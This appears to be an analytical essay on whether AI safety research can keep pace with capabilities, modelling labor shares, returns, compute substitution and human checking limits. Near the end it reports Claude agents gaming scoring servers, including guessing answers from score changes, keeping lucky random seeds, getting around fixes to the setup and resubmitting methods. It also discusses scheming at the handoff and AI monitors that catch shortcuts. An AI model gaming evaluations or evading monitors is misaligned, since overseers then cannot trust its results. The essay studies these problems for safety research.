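When a lab moves AI labor from capabilities to safety, alignment speeds up and capabilities slow down. The safety share appears in both the numerator and the denominator of *R*, so the two effects can be calculated separately. With λ at 0.5, raising the share from 20% to 40% doubles safety labor and multiplies the pace of alignment by 1.41. It also cuts capabilities labor from 80% of the total to 60%, so each point of capability takes 1.15 times as long. Together, the two effects multiply *R* by 1.63.

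When the safety share rises slightly, the fraction of the gain in *R* that comes from slower capabilities equals the safety share itself. At a 6% share, only 6% of the gain comes from the slowdown, and the rest comes from faster safety progress. At 50% the two effects are equal, and above that the slowdown contributes more. This split doesn't depend on λ or ρ, because both effects respond to them equally.

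A lab can speed up safety work without slowing capabilities work if it takes the extra labor from serving customers. Suppose it has 20 units of safety labor and 80 of capabilities labor. Moving 20 units from its customer business to safety raises *R* to 2.12, while moving them from capabilities instead raises it to 2.45.

Gan makes the same comparison in a much more detailed model. When 15% of compute goes to safety and 50% to capabilities, extra safety compute taken from capabilities research reduces the hazard by 25% more than the same amount taken from customers. In the two-equation model, the lab's *R* rises by 30% more when the compute comes from capabilities research. The two models measure different things, so the close match is partly luck, but in both, slowing capabilities has a smaller effect than adding safety work at such a split.

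The delay in months is usually smaller than people might expect. In Gan's model, a lab that halves its capabilities share takes 22.1 months to complete a takeoff that would otherwise take 18. It would take 25.5 months if the lab's compute weren't growing, but compute doubles every six months, so a lab that reaches each stage later has more compute to use there. In the two-equation model, this growth helps alignment research as much as capabilities research, so it can shorten the delay without lowering *R*.

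### How far each input could move

Doubling each input is a convenient way to compare their effects, but some inputs can change more than others. A lab that gives safety 5% of its AI labor can double that share twice and still be at only 20%. With λ at 0.5 and ρ at 3, raising the share from 5% to a third roughly triples *R*, from 0.69 to 2.12. Doubling relative returns, ρ, has a larger effect than doubling the share, but if researchers knew that ρ was between 2.5 and 3.5, that uncertainty would change *R* by a factor of only 1.4. The share would then matter much more. If ρ could be anywhere from 0.5 to 20, the uncertainty about it would matter far more than any realistic change in the share.

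With λ at 0.5 and a required *R* of 1.5, giving safety a third of AI labor is enough for alignment to catch up if ρ is at least 2.1, while giving it 5% is enough only if ρ is at least 6.5. The choice between these shares therefore decides whether alignment catches up only when ρ is at least 2.1 but below 6.5.

That window depends heavily on the exponent λ. It runs from ρ = 1.8 to 3.1 when λ is 0.25, and from 3 to 28.5 when λ is 1. So the more strongly research responds to extra labor, the wider the range of assumptions under which the safety share matters. If extra workers mostly get in each other's way, the bigger concern is whether relative returns are high enough.

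### What a lab can choose

A lab can change its safety share quickly, but it can't choose the returns exponent, and it finds out how far behind alignment was only as it learns more about its systems. It can partly control relative returns, ρ, because better projects or agents trained specifically for safety research would raise them. Better security could also move the danger level further away. But the lab learns how well these efforts worked only after making them, and it has to set a share in the meantime.

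Competition limits even that choice. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model developers of artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human abilities) and find that the split between speed and safety depends on market structure, the developers' resources and the institutions around them. A lab with a close rival may therefore have less freedom to set its safety share, even if it formally controls that share.

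Still, if λ is 0.5, a lab can guard against a low ρ by accepting a modest delay. Raising the safety share from 6% to a third makes alignment research 2.4 times as fast and capabilities research 16% slower. The lab won't have needed that delay if ρ turns out to be 7, but if ρ turns out to be 3, the larger share will have kept it from reaching the danger level with alignment 30 points behind. The slowdown is larger at higher values of λ, but so is the gain in alignment speed. With λ at 1, the same move slows capabilities research by 29% and makes alignment research more than five times as fast.

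Gan studies a related problem in which a regulator has to fix how a lab divides its compute before anyone knows how well safety research works. Among the possibilities Gan tested, committing early to constant shares is only slightly worse than choosing them afterwards. The exception is safety work that also advances capabilities, because the regulator then doesn't know how much will be lost under a given division. In the two-equation model, such work would also add to the capabilities equation, so part of each increase in the safety share would make capabilities reach the danger level sooner and lower *R*.

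## Relative returns to labor and compute in safety and capability research

The relative returns, ρ, affected the result of the two-equation model more than any other input, but the main example assumed a value of 3. Nobody has measured ρ. The closest thing to an estimate is a September 2025 forum comment by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, who tried to work out whether alignment could keep up with capabilities on 5% of a company's resources.

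Greenblatt's way of asking the question defines ρ more concretely. For two capability levels, X and Y, ρ is the labor capabilities researchers need to get from systems at level X to systems at level Y, divided by the labor safety researchers need to get from methods that make level-X systems safe to methods that make level-Y systems safe. If the step takes 300,000 agent-years of capabilities research and 100,000 agent-years of safety research, ρ is 3. Unless the returns exponent λ is 1, the comparison only works for workforces of the same size.

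Greenblatt expects a very large amount of AI labor to become available before capabilities reach the danger level, because each improvement in algorithms takes more work than the last. If capabilities could reach that level with little labor, a 5% share would provide proportionally little labor for safety.

### A forum estimate of whether 5% is enough

Greenblatt was commenting on *The title is reasonable* (Raemon, 2025), a LessWrong post defending the title of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He had suggested that the book's argument might not apply if a million AI systems somewhat smarter than people had each spent 100 years on alignment first. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum, thought a company was very unlikely to get that much work out of its systems without slowing down substantially. Greenblatt disagreed, but admitted he hadn't properly analyzed the question and expected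 to end up more worried.

In the estimate, the company spends 5% of its resources at every stage on reducing the risk of an AI takeover, and it never slows down for long. The 5% excludes safety work that is worth doing for its other benefits, such as fixing reward hacking that spoils training runs. Some of that work would count as safety labor under the definition of *f*, so the safety share in the estimate is somewhat above 5%.

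Greenblatt divides the problem into the periods before and after the handoff, when people turn safety research and its direction over to AI systems. In his example, a system capable enough to take on this work arrives in late 2030, about five years after his comment. AI gives safety research little help for the first three years, then makes it 2.5 times as fast in the fourth year and four times as fast in the fifth. Safety researchers therefore get about 9.5 years' worth of work done in five.

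They have to prevent two failures in that time. The system might be scheming, which Greenblatt considers 40% likely if nobody does anything about it. Even if it isn't scheming, it might be unfit to run safety research, for instance because it has poor judgment on questions whose answers are hard to check.

| Failure at the handoff | 5% spent as companies probably would | 5% spent well |
|---|---|---|
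| The system is scheming | 25% | 15% |
| The system is unfit for another reason | 60% | 20% |
| Greenblatt's overall risk at this stage | 70% | 25% |

The figures are rough. Multiplying the chances of avoiding each failure gives a risk of 70% in the default case, which matches the table, but 32% in the good case, where the table has 25%. Greenblatt later added a note that 60% was too pessimistic.

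Both columns assume the same share. The difference of 45 percentage points comes from how the company uses that share, including whether its safety team seriously prepares for a handoff. In the two-equation model, this is a difference in ρ, not *f*.

Rohin Shah, who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, also found the estimate far too pessimistic. He argued that by the time of the handoff, capabilities research will also need systems with good judgment on hard-to-check tasks, so companies will have a strong reason to build them. Greenblatt replied that capabilities research still gives better feedback. The handoff could also be more gradual than the estimate suggests. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* discusses leaving some tasks entirely to AI while people keep control of others, which it expects to matter well before a full handoff.

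After the handoff, AI systems do the safety work with 5% of the resources, while the other 95% goes to capabilities. Greenblatt assumes the safety work succeeds if the systems complete the equivalent of 20 years of work by more than 100,000 agents before capabilities rise by three standard deviations, roughly the gap between an average professional and the best of several hundred.

The safety agents run at about 40 times human speed, so 20 years of work would take them six months if they didn't improve. Greenblatt puts the chance that capabilities rise by three standard deviations within six months at 65%. But the safety agents would improve too. A rise of one standard deviation makes them as productive as agents running three times as fast, and a rise of two makes them as productive as agents running ten times as fast. On those assumptions, they would finish the work in about 0.05 years,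 or less than three weeks, if the improvement were smooth, and in about 39 days if it came in jumps at one and two standard deviations. Capabilities are much less likely to rise by three standard deviations that quickly, so Greenblatt guesses that alignment has an 80% chance of keeping up.

Combining the two stages gives a 24% chance of success if the company uses its 5% as expected and a 60% chance if it uses it well. Greenblatt thinks reality is messier and mostly more hopeful, partly because people will also pursue plans that don't depend on a handoff. He wrote the estimate quickly and called the modeling badly oversimplified, so its probabilities deserve little weight. But the estimate separates factors that a single ρ combines, and people who replied pointed out two more.

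### Parallel workers and serial time

Habryka noticed that Greenblatt's original example had involved a million agents working for 100 years each, 50 times as much labor as the estimate required. Greenblatt said he had meant the larger figure to illustrate a situation far beyond current methods. The smaller figure was closer to his best guess of how much labor would remove most of the risk, and he said a factor of five in years and ten in agents was within his margin of error. Habryka still disagreed, but found the smaller amount much less implausible.

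An uncertainty of that size matters more than most questions about the share. If 100,000 agents are 5% of a company's workforce, half the workforce is 1 million agents, or ten times as many. The tenfold uncertainty about agents alone is therefore as large as the difference between a 5% share and an even split.

The fivefold uncertainty about years is harder to address with a larger share, because the share determines how many agents work in parallel, not how long they have been working. Raising the share from 5% to a third would give safety about 670,000 agents instead of 100,000, but they would still run at 40 times human speed, so 20 consecutive years of work would still take six months. Having 6.7 times as many agents would still make progress 2.6 times as fast if λ is 0.5. But some research has to happen in order, because researchers can't design a follow-up experiment before seeing the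 result of the first.

The larger share does give safety research some extra serial time, because it slows capabilities research. Capabilities research would have 67% of the agents instead of 95%, so with λ at 0.5 it would take 19% longer to make the same progress. Safety agents that would have had time for 20 years of consecutive work would have time for almost 24.

### Fast takeoff and easy alignment

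Greenblatt had assumed that alignment would need a fixed amount of labor and then asked how fast takeoff might be. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project replied that the two are probably linked. If researchers can learn little about large models from small experiments and theory, capabilities research needs more labor, which slows takeoff, but alignment research needs more labor too. Takeoff would therefore tend to be slower when alignment is harder.

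Greenblatt mostly agreed but gave a counterexample. Intelligence might have a small, simple core that researchers could find largely from first principles, which would make takeoff fast and alignment hard.

If Lifland is right, researchers can be more confident about ρ than about either amount of labor. Suppose each amount is uncertain by a factor of four in either direction (one standard deviation on a logarithmic scale). Then ρ is uncertain by a factor of seven if the two amounts are independent, but by a factor of only 2.4 if their correlation is 0.8. That correlation raises the chance of success from 64% to 79% when the best guess for ρ is twice what a lab needs, and lowers it from 36% to 21% when the best guess is half what the lab needs. These illustrative numbers show why Lifland expected the correlation to push Greenblatt's probability toward one extreme or the other.

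The correlation also makes the share more important. With λ at 0.5, raising the share from 6% to a third multiplies *R*, the progress in alignment per point of capability, by 2.8. That can make up for a ρ 2.4 times lower than expected, but not one seven times lower.

### When ideas get harder to find

So far ρ has been constant. It might instead change as research uses up the easy ideas. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, note that fields such as computer hardware, agriculture and drug development have needed more and more researchers to sustain the same rate of progress. They use a standard equation from the economics of innovation in which progress depends on how much researchers have already achieved. Applied separately to capabilities and alignment, it becomes

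$$\frac{dC}{dt} = a\,[(1-f)L]^{\lambda}\,C^{\,1-\beta_C} \qquad\qquad \frac{dA}{dt} = b\,[fL]^{\lambda}\,A^{\,1-\beta_A}$$

The exponents β measure how quickly ideas get harder to find. If both are 1, the equations reduce to the two-equation model. The levels now need a scale where doubling is meaningful, such as the length of the tasks a system can finish.

Dividing the capabilities equation by *C* gives the growth rate of capabilities:

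$$\frac{1}{C}\frac{dC}{dt} = \frac{a\,[(1-f)L]^{\lambda}}{C^{\,\beta_C}}$$

If AI labor grows steadily, this rate settles at the value that makes the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast. Capabilities then grow λ/β times as fast as labor. This ratio, the *long-run returns* (*r*), is the number of times a level doubles for each doubling of labor. The safety share doesn't affect *r*, so a lab that gives safety more labor gets a higher alignment level but not a higher long-run growth rate.

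On these steady paths, *C* is proportional to [(1 − *f*)*L*] raised to the power *r_C*, and *A* is proportional to (*fL*) raised to the power *r_A*. Dividing one by the other gives

$$\frac{A}{C} = k\,\frac{f^{\,r_A}}{(1-f)^{\,r_C}}\;L^{\,r_A-r_C}$$

where *k* collects the constants. Alignment has caught up when this ratio is at least 1.

If the long-run returns are equal, *L* drops out, and a larger share raises the ratio once, which economists call a level effect. Suppose both returns are 1 and a lab raises its safety share fivefold. Alignment research speeds up at first, then gradually slows as it reaches harder ideas. In the end the alignment level is five times as high as it would have been, and it grows at the old rate. The lab could eventually have reached the same amount of safety labor by waiting, but capabilities would have advanced in the meantime. In Gan's scenario, a constant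 5% share gets twice as much compute after six months, so at that rate it would get five times as much after about 14 months.

If capabilities have the higher long-run returns, the ratio falls as labor grows, whatever the share. Raising the share fivefold multiplies the ratio by 5 to the power *r_A*. Growth in labor by a factor *G* divides it by *G* to the power (*r_C* − *r_A*). The two effects cancel when

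$$G = 5^{\,r_A/(r_C-r_A)}$$

| Long-run returns in capabilities | Long-run returns in safety | Labor growth that cancels a fivefold share |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.75 | 5-fold |
| 1.5 | 1.0 | 25-fold |
| 1.2 | 0.9 | 125-fold |
| 1.2 | 1.0 | 3,125-fold |
| 1.2 | 1.2 | none |

All the returns in the table are illustrative. The formula also ignores the slowdown in capabilities, which helps a little. If the lab raises safety's share of AI labor from 6% to 30%, capabilities research loses about a quarter of its labor. Including that loss raises the 5-fold figure to 9-fold and the 3,125-fold figure to about 18,000-fold.

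### How long a larger share lasts

AI labor can grow very quickly, so a 3,125-fold increase may be less remote than it sounds. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, treats AI labor as compute multiplied by the efficiency of AI systems, so better software increases it even without new chips. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, quote OpenAI's report that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. No human workforce could grow that fast, although the share probably started very small and the figure measures compute rather than useful work.

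Chan and colleagues calculate how fast software might improve once AI does all the research. If compute doesn't become a bottleneck, the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes about 76% as long as the one before. With their method and the illustrative returns in the table, a fivefold share lasts about 11 months when the returns are 1.5 and 0.75, and a little over two years when they are 1.2 and 1.0. The workforce must grow more here, about 11-fold in the first case and 16,000-fold in the second, because accumulated research lags behind a workforce that keeps growing faster.

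The advantage from a larger safety share only has to last until capabilities reach the danger level. Suppose that level is ten times today's and labor grows steadily. If the returns are 1.5 for capabilities and 0.75 for safety, labor grows 4.6-fold by then, and the fivefold share is just enough to keep alignment from falling further behind. If they are 1.2 and 1.0, labor grows 6.8-fold. The larger share multiplies the ratio of alignment to capabilities by five, and the growth in labor cuts it by about a third, so most of the gain remains. Unequal returns matter most when the danger level is far away.

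Researchers have estimated long-run returns only for capabilities. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) compares published central estimates that range from 0.83 for computer chess to 1.89 for language models. Tadepalli's own estimate is 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52. Chan and colleagues warn that computing power grew rapidly during the periods such estimates cover, so some of the progress credited to researchers may have depended on larger computers.

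Cunningham and colleagues estimate long-run returns to research by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. They take both to be growing about threefold a year, which gives returns of 1. A lab could calculate the same ratio for safety if it knew how fast its alignment level was rising, but nobody has a good way to measure that, so there is no direct evidence that safety has lower returns than capabilities. If safety has higher returns, growing labor favors alignment, and giving safety a small constant share of that labor might be enough if the danger level is far enough away.

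Returns can also differ because AI can do more of the tasks in one field than in the other. In Tadepalli's model, research consists of many necessary tasks, and the ones that only people can do limit total output. With his baseline numbers, a field in which AI can do 90% of the tasks can produce at most about 370 times what its human researchers would produce alone, even with unlimited AI labor. If AI can do only half the tasks, the limit is about six times. Tadepalli models AI research as a whole, so applying these limits to safety is speculative. But if safety research were near such a limit, a larger share of AI labor would add almost nothing. The field would need more people, or AI systems that could do more of the tasks.

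### Experimental compute as a second input

Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If a lab gets ten times as many research agents but no more chips for their experiments, most of the new agents might have to wait to run them. How much this matters depends on how easily labor can replace compute.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, the economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu combine research compute *K* and labor *L* into a single amount of research effort:

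$$F = \left(\gamma K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-\gamma)L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

γ is the weight of compute relative to labor. The *elasticity of substitution*, σ, measures how easily one can replace the other. Labor and compute are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. Suppose they start out equal and have equal weight, and labor then grows 100-fold while compute stays the same. Research effort grows 30-fold if σ is 2. If σ is 0.5, it grows less than twofold, no matter how much more labor the lab adds.

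Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They looked at how research compute per employee changed as labor became more expensive relative to compute. Their estimate was 2.58, so labor and compute looked like good substitutes.

They then tried a version in which labs need experiments close to the size of their largest models, so the number of such experiments matters rather than the raw amount of compute. They estimated σ at −0.10. σ can't be negative in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that labor can't replace experiments at all.

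The two versions disagree because the price of compute fell while the price of a frontier experiment rose. Labs spent a growing share of their research budgets on compute. If compute was getting cheaper relative to researchers, this suggests that labs were replacing researchers with compute. But the largest models grew so fast that an experiment near their size became more expensive, even relative to researchers' rising pay. The growing share then suggests that labs couldn't replace these experiments with researchers' work.

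The data aren't good enough to show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that every lab always used a third as much compute for research as for training, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption wouldn't bias the results if the true ratio were different but constant, but it would if the ratio changed over time. The frontier version is especially vulnerable to this bias because the assumption keeps the number of frontier experiments constant. Cunningham and colleagues cite a different estimate for the same company and year, in which experiments took 90% of research and development compute and final training runs took only 10%. The two estimates probably use different definitions of research, but the gap between them shows how little outsiders know about how labs divide their compute. Whitfill and Wu are also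 coauthors of the Cunningham paper, which describes their earlier findings as inconclusive.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest that labs randomly vary how much labor and compute teams get and compare the teams' progress. A survey, which would take far fewer resources, could ask research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Surveying the managers of safety and capabilities teams separately would give the first direct evidence on whether the two fields respond differently to added labor and compute.

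That difference could matter more than the safety share. If labor again grows 100-fold, λ is 0.5, and σ is 0.5 in capabilities research and 2 in safety research, *R* almost quadruples without any change in the share. That is more than the lab would gain by raising the share from 6% to a third. If the two values of σ are swapped, *R* falls by the same factor. Anthropic's remark that safety research usually needs less compute than training frontier models is weak evidence for the favorable case, since a field can need little compute and still be unable to replace it with labor.

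A lab that increases only one input may also gain less than it expects. If σ is 0.5 in safety research, five times as much AI labor with the same compute raises research effort by only 67%, while five times as much of both raises it fivefold. A pledge to give safety a third of a lab's research agents could therefore achieve little if the agents lacked the compute to run experiments.

### Shrinking safety experiments

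Safety researchers who are short of compute could use the extra labor to design experiments that need less compute. *AIs at the current capability level may be important for future safety* gives an example in which an AI researcher uses 1,000 forward passes (single runs of a model's network) to set up an experiment that takes a million. It would be worth spending ten times as much labor, or 10,000 passes, to find an equally informative experiment on a model that takes a hundredth of the compute to run. The total would fall from about a million passes to the equivalent of 20,000, so the lab could run 50 such experiments with the same compute. Even if each were only half as informative, the lab would learn 25 times as much.

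The post acknowledges that real trade-offs will be messier, since extra labor can't fully recover what a larger experiment would have shown. It still predicts that spending a lot of AI labor on shrinking experiments will be worthwhile at some point, and calls it plausible that much future safety research will use models about as capable as those available when it was written. Smaller models may also be easier to trust. For example, to test a method for detecting misalignment, researchers can train hidden bad behavior into one copy of a model and check whether the method can tell it from an untouched copy. This test doesn't work if the untouched copy is already scheming.

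Shrinking experiments once doesn't permanently remove the bottleneck. The frontier version of Whitfill and Wu's model includes a factor for how far researchers can extrapolate from small experiments. If an experiment at a thousandth of the full size is just as informative, a lab can run a thousand times as many. But a fixed factor doesn't change how well labor can replace experiments, so AI labor would have to keep finding ways to shrink them as models grew.

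Capabilities researchers can use the same method, so it raises ρ only if it works better for safety. They can already predict some results of large training runs from very small ones, which gives them a head start. Chan and colleagues caution, however, that small experiments may reveal little about what works at the largest scales. Safety researchers also face the problem that some dangerous behavior may appear only in models capable enough to plan it.

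Shah argued in the LessWrong discussion that many kinds of safety research can do without such models. Interpretability researchers can make a lot of basic progress on models that aren't scheming, and researchers who work on controlling untrustworthy systems can use models they have prompted or trained to misbehave. Buck Shlegeris, who leads Redwood Research, replied that it was unclear whether this progress would reduce the risk from scheming. Research on how scheming arises is probably the hardest to do at a small scale. Shah was fairly hopeful even about this research, because the experiments probably don't require models to work on long tasks, while capabilities research probably will.

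## Verification bottlenecks: when more safety labor adds little

More AI labor and compute give a lab more safety results, but its models become better aligned only if researchers can tell which results are right. Suppose 1,000 agents each propose a way to stop a model from deceiving its users, and 50 of the proposals work. If the lab can't tell which 50, its models are no safer than before. The lab may even be worse off, because it might deploy a stronger system while relying on one of the 950 proposals that don't work.

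Evaluation is one of the main obstacles Carlsmith discusses in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* Developers make AI better at a task by rewarding good work in training, or by trying variations and keeping the ones that help. Both methods require recognizing good work. If developers can't, the AI may learn to play to the evaluators' biases or to cheat on the test, or the researchers may have no idea what to make of its output. These failures can occur without deliberate deception by the AI, which is a separate problem.

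### Judging the work and judging the worker

People can check a piece of work by examining it or by examining how it was produced. In Carlsmith's example, a physicist can check a string theory textbook by following its arguments, while someone else might rely on the authors' reputations and the peer review. Most checking mixes the two. A manager who reviews an employee's code might catch honest mistakes but miss bugs the employee hid on purpose. The review is still good enough if the manager has reason to trust the employee.

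Carlsmith argues that researchers have to examine an AI system's alignment work more closely than a colleague's, because they usually have good evidence that their colleagues are trying to get the right answer and less evidence that AI systems are. This helps answer the objection that if human researchers could ever solve alignment themselves, they should also be able to recognize a solution that an AI system produces. Researchers also disagree about which existing alignment research is good, which makes it hard to say what standard an AI system should meet.

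AI can help with checking, for instance by splitting a hard question into easier ones or by arguing both sides in front of a human judge. Carlsmith doubts that this always works. A huge team of average crowd workers would struggle to check new research in string theory, even if each checked only a small piece. He is more hopeful about checking work at the level of the best human researchers than work far beyond that level.

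### Adding a checking limit to the model

Let *H* be a lab's checking capacity, for example in reviewer-hours per week, and let *v* be the checking that each unit of safety labor's output needs. The useful safety labor is then

$$U = \frac{fL}{1 + v f L/H}$$

and *U* replaces *fL* in the alignment equation. The formula is easier to understand upside down:

$$\frac{1}{U} = \frac{1}{fL} + \frac{v}{H}$$

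Each unit of useful work takes time to produce and time to check. More AI labor shortens only the production time, so the amount of useful work, *U*, can never exceed *H*/*v*, the total time available for checking divided by the time needed to check one unit.

The *checking load*, *vfL*/*H*, is the amount of checking the work needs divided by the amount the lab can do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a person needs one hour to check 100 hours of an agent's work. A reviewer who works 40 hours a week can then check 4,000 agent-hours, the output of about 24 agents working around the clock. A lab with 100,000 safety agents, the number in Greenblatt's estimate, would need about 4,200 reviewers to check everything. With 470 reviewers, its checking load would be about 9.

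| Checking load | Fraction of safety labor that is useful | Gain in useful labor from doubling the share | Gain from halving *v* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91% | 83% | 5% |
| 1 | 50% | 33% | 33% |
| 3 | 25% | 14% | 60% |
| 9 | 10% | 5% | 82% |

At a load of 9, doubling the safety share adds only about 5% to useful labor, because nearly all the extra work waits for a reviewer. Halving the checking each result needs adds about 82%, as does doubling the number of reviewers.

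In the earlier 20% case, with λ at 0.5, doubling the safety share multiplied *R*, the progress in alignment per point of capability, by 1.63. With a checking load of 9, it multiplies *R* by only 1.18. About 85% of that smaller gain comes from slower capabilities progress, because the lab has moved a quarter of its capabilities labor to safety. Leaving those agents idle would therefore raise *R* by almost as much.

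The limit also raises the share of labor the lab must give to safety. The threshold was 20% when ρ was 3 and checking added no load. If the load is 9 at a 20% share, the threshold rises to 91%, which would nearly end capabilities research. To lower the threshold to a third of labor, the lab would have to cut *v* by a factor of 15. Nobody has measured *v* for alignment research, so these figures show only how sensitive the model is to it.

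The formula is too optimistic in assuming that unchecked work is useless but harmless. A lab with a long queue may tell its reviewers to hurry. They then check more results per hour, which looks like a fall in *v*, but they also approve more wrong ones.

### Why takeoff speed matters again

In the two-equation model, total labor *L* canceled out of *R*, so a faster takeoff brought the same outcome sooner. It no longer cancels if only safety research has a checking limit:

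$$R = \rho\left(\frac{f}{1-f}\cdot\frac{1}{1+vfL/H}\right)^{\lambda}$$

If *L* grows while *H* stays the same, *R* falls. Suppose the load is 9 and the lab's AI labor suddenly quadruples. With λ at 0.5, capabilities research becomes twice as fast, but useful safety labor grows by only 8% and alignment research speeds up by only 4%. By the time capabilities reach the danger level, alignment has made only 52% of the progress it would have made without the extra labor. Once reviewers set the pace of alignment, its progress depends mainly on how many months they have.

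More reviewers would help, but a lab can't train experts as fast as it can start new agents. If AI systems could do the checking reliably, *H* would grow along with *L*, the load would stay constant, and takeoff speed would again make no difference.

Takeoff speed also has no effect on *R* if checking limits both kinds of research equally. Suppose capabilities results need as much checking as safety results, and the lab divides its reviewers in the same proportion as its AI labor. The formulas for useful safety labor and useful capabilities labor then have the same denominator, which cancels in their ratio. *R* returns to its original formula, so the safety share matters as much as it did without a checking limit.

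A lab might instead have separate, fixed teams of reviewers for safety and capabilities, both with far more work than they can check. Each field's useful labor is then close to its own *H*/*v*, so *L* still cancels, and the result depends on how the reviewers are divided, with the safety share of AI labor barely mattering. In the invented lab described earlier, safety had 15% of the research staff. If the staff did all the checking and *v* was the same in both fields, safety would get about 15% of the useful labor even with half of the agents.

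### What makes research easy to check

The value of *v* depends on the kind of research. Carlsmith calls research "number go up" when people can judge it by a single measurement, such as how well a model predicts text. Capabilities research has many such measurements, and alignment research has some, including how often a model cheats or flatters its user.

Much of the rest of alignment research resembles ordinary science. Researchers need judgment to decide whether an experiment was well designed and what its result means, but they can test their interpretations with further experiments. Carlsmith thinks people have a good record of evaluating this kind of work, but a much worse record with what he calls conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future. There, they mostly have to think about an argument and decide whether they believe it. Some alignment research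 is conceptual, such as an argument that a training method will still work on systems far more capable than any that exist.

Machine-checked mathematics is at the other extreme. A proof assistant such as Lean checks every step of a proof against fixed logical rules. People still have to read the theorem and its definitions to make sure that the proof establishes the right claim, but they don't have to read the proof itself. A proof of ten million lines can therefore need no more human checking than a proof of ten lines, so AI labor can grow enormously without creating a backlog of proofs for people to check. A proof assistant would also reject the convincing but false proofs that language models have written in ordinary prose.

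Safety researchers can use these tools for some tasks, such as verifying that software meets its specification. But nobody knows how to write "this system will not deceive its users" as a theorem about a large neural network. A computer can also confirm that an experiment's code runs correctly, but that doesn't show whether the experiment measures honesty.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute make a similar distinction in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026). They call a task *crisp* if experts can reliably agree on whether someone has done it correctly, and *fuzzy* if it lacks clear criteria. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to check. For example, anyone can see whether a photograph contains a bus. The problem is fuzzy tasks on which human judgment is systematically wrong, and Bowkis and colleagues think alignment research has many of these.

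### Claude on a safety problem with a score

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an experiment the company ran in April to test what happens when checking is easy. The task was weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model trains a stronger one. The weak model stands in for people who have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The score is the percentage of the performance gap recovered. It is 0% if the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and 100% if it does as well as it would have if trained on correct answers.

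Two researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine Claude agents then worked on the problem for five days. They proposed ideas, ran experiments, shared their findings and sent their models' answers to a server that returned a score. They recovered 97% of the gap in 800 agent-hours, at a cost of about $18,000.

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the full report on the experiment, adds that Wen, Qiu and colleagues spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' solutions than they would have needed to come up with them. In the model, this means *v* was low, so extra labor was productive. Anthropic had deliberately picked a problem with a single objective score, which most alignment problems lack.

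Even here, the agents found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. Some changed one answer at a time and watched the score to work out the correct answers. Others trained models from many random starting points and kept the one that scored best by chance. On a coding task, agents ran the programs instead of having the strong model judge whether they were correct. The researchers hadn't predicted any of these tricks. They disqualified the cheating entries they found, but agents got around several attempts to fix the setup.

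The methods also worked less well outside the original test. The best one recovered 94% of the gap on mathematics but 47% on coding, which was still twice the human result. The second-best recovered 75% on mathematics and made coding performance worse. When the researchers tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production system, the model improved by half a point, which could easily have been noise. Wen and colleagues suspect that their own setup was at fault. Anthropic's summary says the method tried on Sonnet 4 was the agents' most effective, but the full report describes one that had recovered 78% in the original test, so the 97% method may never have been tested at full scale.

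A lab learns little about its own models from a 97% score on two small ones. It needs tests that predict which methods will transfer to its models, and people have to design those tests and make sure agents can't game them. Wen and colleagues conclude that this work is becoming the main bottleneck, instead of proposing ideas and carrying them out.

### Ten alignment failures and a stricter test

Anthropic's follow-up in August, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), addressed the problem of transfer. Claude agents tried to fix ten faults in small open models, including deception, sycophancy and making up facts. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. They trained a model for about 30 minutes with each method they proposed and received a score based on three to five public benchmarks. The researchers rejected methods that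 made the model noticeably worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

The best methods closed 26% of the gap to a perfect score for sycophancy and 96% for reward hacking, with the other faults in between. For all ten faults, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods the researchers selected for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times as large and usually did well in conversations designed to provoke bad behavior. This is much better evidence of transfer than the April experiment gave. Using several benchmarks seems to have been important, since methods that agents had tuned on only one didn't generalize.

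The comparison with people is less clear. Twenty-eight safety researchers had up to eight hours each to propose a method, and the agents beat the best human proposal on all seven faults that the researchers worked on. But the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. In its summary of the study, Anthropic also compares the average of the agents' best results over several runs (85% on deception) with the average for all the human ideas (20%). The agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human one.

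The agents produced 1,601 methods, too many for people to check by rerunning them, so the researchers found ways to reduce the checking. Each agent had to write a short paper explaining its method before it saw any results, so it couldn't invent a justification afterwards. One AI monitor read the code for forbidden shortcuts, and another checked that the code matched the paper. A later review found cheating in 39 cases (2.4%), mostly by agents that resubmitted the same method in the hope of a luckier score. Chen and colleagues warn that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, so the same review might miss more cheating by agents that were.

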